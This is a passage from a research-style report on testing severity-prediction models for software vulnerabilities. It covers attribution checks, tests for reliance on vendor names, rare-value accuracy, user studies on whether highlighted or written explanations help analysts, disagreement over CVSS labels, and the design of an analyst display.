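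The researchers also tested whether SHAP's word lists work as rules. They looked for "exclusive" words, which had a SHAP score of zero for every value except one, and assigned that value to any description containing the word. If a description had exclusive words for several values, they used the value of the most frequent word, and they tried several ways of breaking ties. The rules covered 63% of the records, and the best version was right for 53.7% of these. Always answering Network would probably have done better, since NIST gave that value to 76.2% of the 2024 records in the study by Dixit and colleagues. A word that matters for only one value can therefore still predict it poorly, because the model combines the word with the rest of the text.

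A second set of rules used words that occur only in records with the same value. These rules covered 46.67% of the records (38,217) and made no mistakes, so the researchers propose using them as a first filter before the model. However, they tested the rules on the same records they had taken the words from, which guarantees perfect accuracy. A file name that occurs in only one description is exclusive to that record's value, but it doesn't help predict the value of a new record. Such a filter needs testing on later records before use.

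### A procedure for checking a severity model

The check starts with the data. Evaluators search the descriptions for printed scores and vectors and remove them. They group descriptions that are nearly identical apart from product names and version numbers, and keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. They then train the model on older records and test it on newer ones.

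The next step is to list the most important words for each value, using an attribution method that keeps signs and averaging each word's score over the descriptions that contain it. Any vendor names, product names, punctuation or stock phrases on the list are worth investigating.

**Swapping vendor names.** The vendor swap described earlier should use a competitor's product of the same type, such as another router. The control changes only the version numbers in the same descriptions. If the vendor swap changes 40 of 500 Attack Vector predictions and the control changes 3, the model relies on the names in at least some records. If both change about 40, the model is simply unstable.

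Editing the decisive phrase in a description tests whether the model reads the right evidence. The tester writes a description with a clear vector, alters one fact at a time and checks that the right metric changes. For example, the model should give "An unauthenticated remote attacker can send a crafted request to read and change all data and stop the service" the same 9.8 as the Flash Player flaw.

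| New fact in the description | Expected change | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs an administrator account | Privileges Required: None to High | 7.2 |
| The attacker has to plug in a USB device | Attack Vector: Network to Physical | 6.8 |
| A user has to open a crafted link | User Interaction: None to Required | 8.8 |
| The attacker can only stop the service | Confidentiality and Integrity: High to None | 7.5 |

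All the other metrics should stay the same. If Privileges Required remains None after the first edit, either the model does not use the phrase or something else in the text outweighs it. Changing the type of flaw while keeping the stated privileges and impacts is a good way to look for other influences. Wording each fact in several ways also helps, because a model trained on templates may recognise "high privileged attacker" but not "someone with an administrator account".

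**Comparing the transformer with a simple model** takes little effort, since Dixit and colleagues trained and tested all their word-count models in nine minutes. *Fighting N-Day Vulnerabilities with Automated CVSS Vector Prediction at Disclosure* (Elbaz, Rilling and Morin, 2020) presents another option, a linear model designed to be easy to explain. The most interesting attributions are then those for records that only the transformer gets right, because context may have helped there.

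A second simple model, trained only on vendor and product names, shows how strong that shortcut could be. On data like Dixit and colleagues', always answering Network is right on Attack Vector 76.2% of the time, so the names-only model would have to do clearly better than that to show that names predict Attack Vector.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still almost never predict the rare values, so it helps to inspect those separately. The figures below are the shares of 2024 records to which NIST and Phi-3.5-mini gave each of four rarer values.

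| Value | NIST | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: Low | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Privileges Required: High | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Attack Complexity: High | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Attack Vector: Adjacent | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Phi-3.5-mini predicted Availability: Low so rarely that it could have found at most about 2% of the records with that value. Airey used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each value, and found systematic weaknesses on rare values that ordinary accuracy did not show. For Attack Complexity in the 2024 data, always answering Low gives an accuracy of 94.3% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

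Giving rare values more weight in training can help, but it can also make other predictions worse. When Dixit and colleagues did this with their word-count model, the share of Low-severity records it recognised rose from 6.2% to 19.2%, while the share of fully correct vectors fell from 44.1% to 40.5%.

When the model misses a rare value, the label may be wrong, so it makes sense to check the vendor's advisory first. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* warns that models trained on NVD scores can inherit the database's errors and biases. If the label is right, the signed attributions can help find the cause of the mistake. For a record with Availability: Low that the model rated High, "partial denial of service" may have counted towards Low but been outweighed by "buffer overflow". If the phrase hardly counted, the model probably hasn't learned to associate it with Low,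 and the training data may need more examples of it.

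## Whether highlighted words help analysts judge a score

An analyst who receives a predicted score has to decide whether to accept it. Highlighted words help only if they lead the analyst to accept more of the right predictions or reject more of the wrong ones. An explanation can pass every faithfulness test without doing this, because those tests don't involve a reader.

### More trust and better-placed trust

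Suppose an analyst checks 100 predictions for User Interaction, and 80 of them are right. The metric has only two values, so rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the correct value, and rejecting a right one always gives a wrong value. These invented figures compare three displays:

| Display | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | All predictions accepted | Correct final values |
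|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 74 | 10 | 84 | 84 |
| Highlights that only raise trust | 78 | 14 | 92 | 84 |
| Highlights that improve judgement | 78 | 6 | 84 | 92 |

Highlights that only raise trust make the analyst accept four more correct predictions and four more wrong ones. The final values are no better than without highlights, although the analyst would probably report trusting the system more. Highlights that improve judgement produce what researchers call appropriate reliance. The analyst accepts as many predictions as without highlights, but gets eight more values right.

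Whether extra trust helps also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 95 times out of 100 and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the trust-raising highlights would increase the number of correct values from about 90 to 94, which is still fewer than the 95 that analysts would get by accepting all 100 predictions without reading anything.

### Experiments with highlighted words

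*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many published successes, people did better with a model's help than alone, but worse than the model alone. In one earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI's explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written text for the logic questions. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people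 more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Highlights can mislead people even when they accurately reflect the model's calculation. In a pilot study with 150 crowd workers, the highlights on beer reviews came directly from the weights of a logistic regression model, yet seeing them made people rely more on the model's wrong predictions. Highlighting evidence for both positive and negative sentiment weakened this effect, but overall accuracy was better when only evidence for the predicted class was highlighted.

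Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do (Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal who led the study above). Their 32 participants, students with some training in computer science or statistics, studied examples of a model's predictions and then guessed its output for new inputs. After seeing explanations for the same examples, they guessed again. In a second test, they saw an explained prediction and guessed how the model would respond to an edited copy of the input. The model's right and wrong predictions were equally common, so knowing the true answer didn't help participants guess its output.

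On film reviews, participants guessed correctly 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. None of the other four methods clearly helped on text either. LIME did raise accuracy by 11.3 points on tables of personal data such as age and occupation. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a good reason not to judge a severity display by whether analysts like it.

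The edited-copy test would suit severity models. An analyst could see "Authenticated users can delete files" with its highlights and then guess the model's Privileges Required value for "Remote users can delete files". If analysts guess no better with the highlights than without them, they haven't learned from the highlights how the model treats "Authenticated".

In security, the closest experiment is *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), in which 389 people recruited online scored vulnerabilities with a tool that shows keyword cues. The tool did not consistently improve accuracy across levels of expertise, but it helped with some types of flaw, such as out-of-bounds writes, and with the Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and Scope metrics. Participants also improved with practice, so the tool may be useful for training.

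The benefit on Privileges Required is encouraging because models perform worst on that metric. However, the tool could make people more confident, which is a risk where their accuracy doesn't improve. The cues supported people's own scoring rather than explaining a model's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether highlights help analysts catch a model's mistakes.

### Evidence written by a language model

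Some newer systems write explanations of their predictions. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents EAVA, which predicts the CVSS metrics from a bug report and writes an analysis for each value. It also processes screenshots and code in the report and looks up what the affected software does.

Eight security practitioners with three to five years of experience tested EAVA on 40 vulnerabilities. They made 320 judgements, one for each metric of each vulnerability. For each judgement they had the report, the CVSS standard, EAVA's value and analysis, and a set of similar past vulnerabilities. They chose a value themselves and rated the evidence on a five-point scale.

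EAVA's value was right in 284 cases. Participants rated the evidence 4 or 5 for usefulness in 275 of these, and its average ratings for factuality, relevance and completeness were all above 4.6.

The other 36 cases are more informative, because only a wrong prediction can mislead anyone. Participants chose the correct value in 12 of them. Pan and colleagues conclude that analysts are unlikely to be misled, but a one-third success rate is low, and the small number of cases gives it a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

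Pan and colleagues found that in 18 of the 24 failures, either the public information didn't determine a single value or the NVD's value might be inappropriate. In one example, a flaw in unpacking ZIP files let attackers read and change data. The report mentioned no effect on availability, yet the NVD rated Availability High, while EAVA and the security company Snyk chose None. Leaving out these 18 cases would raise the participants' success rate to 12 out of 18. But that rate is too generous, because some of the 12 successes may also have had doubtful labels.

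The evidence for wrong predictions was about as factual as the evidence for right ones, but participants rated it lower for relevance and completeness. EAVA usually identified the flaw correctly but then misapplied the CVSS criteria or gave evidence too general to support one particular value. For example, "the attacker sends a crafted request to the server" may be true, but it doesn't show whether the attacker needs an account. Checking that sentence against the report wouldn't reveal the problem, so it is more useful to ask whether the evidence would fit another value of the metric equally well.

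The study had no group that worked without the evidence, so it can't show whether the evidence improved participants' decisions. If participants accepted every correct prediction, they reached 296 correct values out of 320 (92.5%), compared with 88.8% for EAVA alone. The paper doesn't report how many correct predictions they rejected, so the true figure may be lower.

Pan and colleagues also write that EAVA helps analysts work more efficiently, but they report times only for the software, which takes about 26 seconds to analyse a report and another 85 to find similar past cases. Participants consulted the past cases for 89 judgements and found them useful in 78, mostly when they felt unsure about the report alone. Fetching these cases only on request would save most of the computing time.

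### Why a written reason also needs a faithfulness test

Written reasons can include information that highlighting can't. The bug report for CVE-2024-46958 describes wrong folder permissions after files synchronise, which leaves Local, Adjacent and Network all plausible as the attack vector. The affected program is a cloud storage client, which points to Network, but that fact isn't in the report. A written reason can mention it, and can also mention that a report contains no evidence about privileges. However, a written reason can contain claims that the report doesn't support, whereas highlighted words always come from the text. Written reasons also take longer to read than highlighted words, which an analyst can take in at a glance.

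A fluent reason may also have little to do with how the model chose the value. Pan and colleagues first trained EAVA on reasoning written by a language model that had been given the correct value and the features that distinguish it from the other values. They then used reinforcement learning, in which EAVA practised choosing values itself. A model trained this way could still choose Network because of a vendor's name and then write a sound argument about remote attackers.

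Training EAVA to write reasons raised its average Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure that allows for rare values, by 20.1% compared with a version trained without them. This suggests that the reasoning matters in general, but it doesn't show that the reason given for a particular record determined the value EAVA predicted for it.

A language model of this kind writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the value can't have influenced it. Pan and colleagues tried both orders with three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. Putting the reasoning first gave similar or slightly worse results, so there is no sign that it helped those models choose the value.

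An evaluator can also apply the deletion tests to a model's stated reason, by deleting the facts it cites instead of the highlighted words. If the model writes its reasoning before choosing a value, the evaluator can also edit that reasoning. Suppose the model writes "the attacker needs an ordinary account" and then chooses Privileges Required: Low. The evaluator changes the sentence to "the attacker needs no account" and lets the model continue. If it still chooses Low, that sentence probably didn't determine the value.

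### When experts disagree about the right value

All these tests of decisions need a correct answer, but experts often disagree on CVSS scores. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common kinds of flaw, four per person.

| Flaw | Metric | Participants' choices | Value according to the CVSS documents |
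|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaw | Attack Vector | Network about 70%, Local about 30% | Network |
| Acrobat flaw, triggered by opening a malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Local about 60%, Network about 40% | Local |
| Cross-site scripting through a malicious link | User Interaction | Required 76% | Required |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a website | User Interaction | Required 58% | Required |
| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, Changed about 40% | Changed |
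| Three other flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, Changed about 40% | Unchanged |

Participants' answers on Scope split in nearly the same way whether the right value was Changed or Unchanged. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." CVSS-BERT's accuracy of over 95% on Scope therefore probably reflects how well it learned the NVD's scoring habits, so an explanation of a Scope prediction would describe those habits.

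Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of the flaws, and 68% gave at least one a different severity level than they had the first time. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the documented values.

Official sources also differ. Miranda and colleagues found that the NVD and the CNA gave different vectors to 72% of the 2023 vulnerabilities for which CNAs had reported scores. Both can be right. The NVD gave the Log4Shell flaw a 10.0 because the worst case is possible in some products. The vendor of a password manager with the same flaw scored it 8.6 because an attacker would need a valid client certificate. A model that reads only the general description can't account for that requirement.

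In other cases, the disagreement comes from the text. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* examined 159 groups of Microsoft records that shared a description, flaw type and product. Microsoft's own vectors differed within 75 of the groups, and the NVD's differed within 62. A model that reads only the description must make the same prediction and highlight the same words for every record in a group, so it will be wrong about some records wherever the vectors differ.

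The study also includes CVE-2019-5736, which lets an attacker break out of a software container. Two analysts had carried out this attack themselves. The NVD rated Privileges Required as None, but the analysts chose High because the attack needs administrator rights inside the container. That change alone lowers the score from 8.6 to 7.7. For Attack Complexity, SUSE and Red Hat used one description and chose High, while the NVD and Canonical used another and chose Low. The wording probably influenced the scorers, much as it influences a model.

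Agreement between CNAs and the NVD seems to have improved recently, though some of the improvement may not be real. Before February 2025, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, compared with 16% afterwards. A record that only the CNA has scored counts as agreement in these figures, so measured agreement rises if the NVD scores fewer records.

Differences between sources also affect model accuracy. When the same researchers reproduced CVSS-BERT and tested it on individual CNAs, its User Interaction accuracy for Wordfence, a WordPress security company, was about 40% below the published figure. An analyst at Wordfence might see sensible highlights beside a value that the company would not choose.

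Airey's work included a user study. Its information sheet, the University of Otago's *Evaluating the Interpretability and Clarity of CVE Descriptions for CVSS Scoring* (2025), set a target of 150 to 300 adults with some familiarity with technology. Participants would read 10 short descriptions, judge how well each justified its assigned CVSS value, and highlight or explain the part that supported or contradicted it. Descriptions that left out necessary details made people uncertain too. Because the survey asked people for their own highlights, it provides evidence about the descriptions but doesn't test whether a model's highlights help.

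A prediction that differs from the official value is not always the model's mistake. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that six language models got many of the same records wrong, and that combining their answers barely helped. When several models get the same record wrong, the cause may well be its description or label.

### Choosing what to display

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, showing the model's confidence worked as well as showing explanations, so a severity display should start with the confidence. The probabilities need to be checked on records newer than the training data. About 90% of the predictions made with about 90% confidence should be right. If only 75% are, analysts who see the confidence will be encouraged to trust the predictions too much.

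Two colours can separate words that count for a value from words that count against it, which makes errors easier to spot, as in the earlier case where "file" outweighed "remote attackers". Some readers can't tell red from green, so colour shouldn't be the only signal. *User-Friendly Security Assessment System Using a CVSS V4.0 Dashboard* describes an interface that adds patterns and text labels. In running text, solid and dotted underlines would also distinguish the two kinds of word.

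The colours should show the evidence for the predicted value over the most likely alternative, such as None over Low. The beer-review pilot suggests that this reduces misplaced trust but also somewhat lowers overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise, explaining the alternative only when the model was unsure. This didn't significantly improve accuracy, although there were signs that people became better at judging when to agree with the AI. For severity scoring, showing the alternative whenever the two probabilities are close seems reasonable, since an analyst's judgement matters most for those records.

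Whole phrases are easier to interpret than single words. If only "authentication" is highlighted in "no authentication required", a hurried reader may take it as evidence that the attacker needs an account. A tool can score the whole phrase by adding up the signed scores of its words or, better, by deleting the phrase and measuring how much the prediction changes. But a phrase score can hide that nearly all of it comes from "required", in which case the model may not be using the phrase's meaning. The individual word scores should therefore remain available on request.

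A notice about missing evidence matters most for the impact metrics. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, 67 of the participants' comments about lacking the context to choose a value concerned the three impacts, compared with 18 for Attack Complexity and 16 for Privileges Required. A simple notice could rely on keyword lists like those in *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), which treats "remote attacker", for example, as a sign that a description contains information about the attacker. Such lists miss unusual wording, so the notice should report only that the software found no explicit statement. The notice could also appear when the model predicts the same value almost as strongly for a text without content.

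The official definitions of the two closest values should also appear next to the prediction. About 30% of participants in Wunder and colleagues' study had never read the CVSS documents, and those who consulted them while scoring did better. This correlation doesn't show that consulting the documents improved their scoring, but two short definitions are easy to add.

If several sources have scored the flaw, the display can include their values. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025) proposes a label that prints the most common product name and version in black and conflicting ones in lighter grey. Giving each CVSS value equal prominence and naming its source would be safer, because sources may copy one another and a vendor may know something the others don't.

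Here is how these choices might look for Privileges Required, using the invented description "A flaw in the report module lets an attacker with access to the settings page read stored files."

| Part of the display | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | None 55%, Low 41%, High 4% |
| Counts towards None over Low | "lets an attacker" |
| Counts towards Low over None | "with access to the settings page" |
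| Notice | No explicit mention of an account or login found |
| Definitions | None: the attacker needs no access beforehand. Low: the attacker needs an ordinary user's rights. |
| Other sources | Vendor: Low. NVD: not scored. |

None of these studies tested this combination, so a team should test it with its own analysts, using records whose vectors several experts have agreed on. Half the analysts would see only the prediction and its confidence, and the other half would see the full display. The team would record how often each group accepts correct predictions, how often it accepts wrong ones, and how long each decision takes. With 200 judgements of wrong predictions in each group, the margin of error for the difference in acceptance rates would be about 10 percentage points.

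A random sample would contain few wrong predictions, so the team has to add extra ones. The team can then estimate the effect in daily use by applying the two acceptance rates to the model's real accuracy, as in the table of 100 predictions above.
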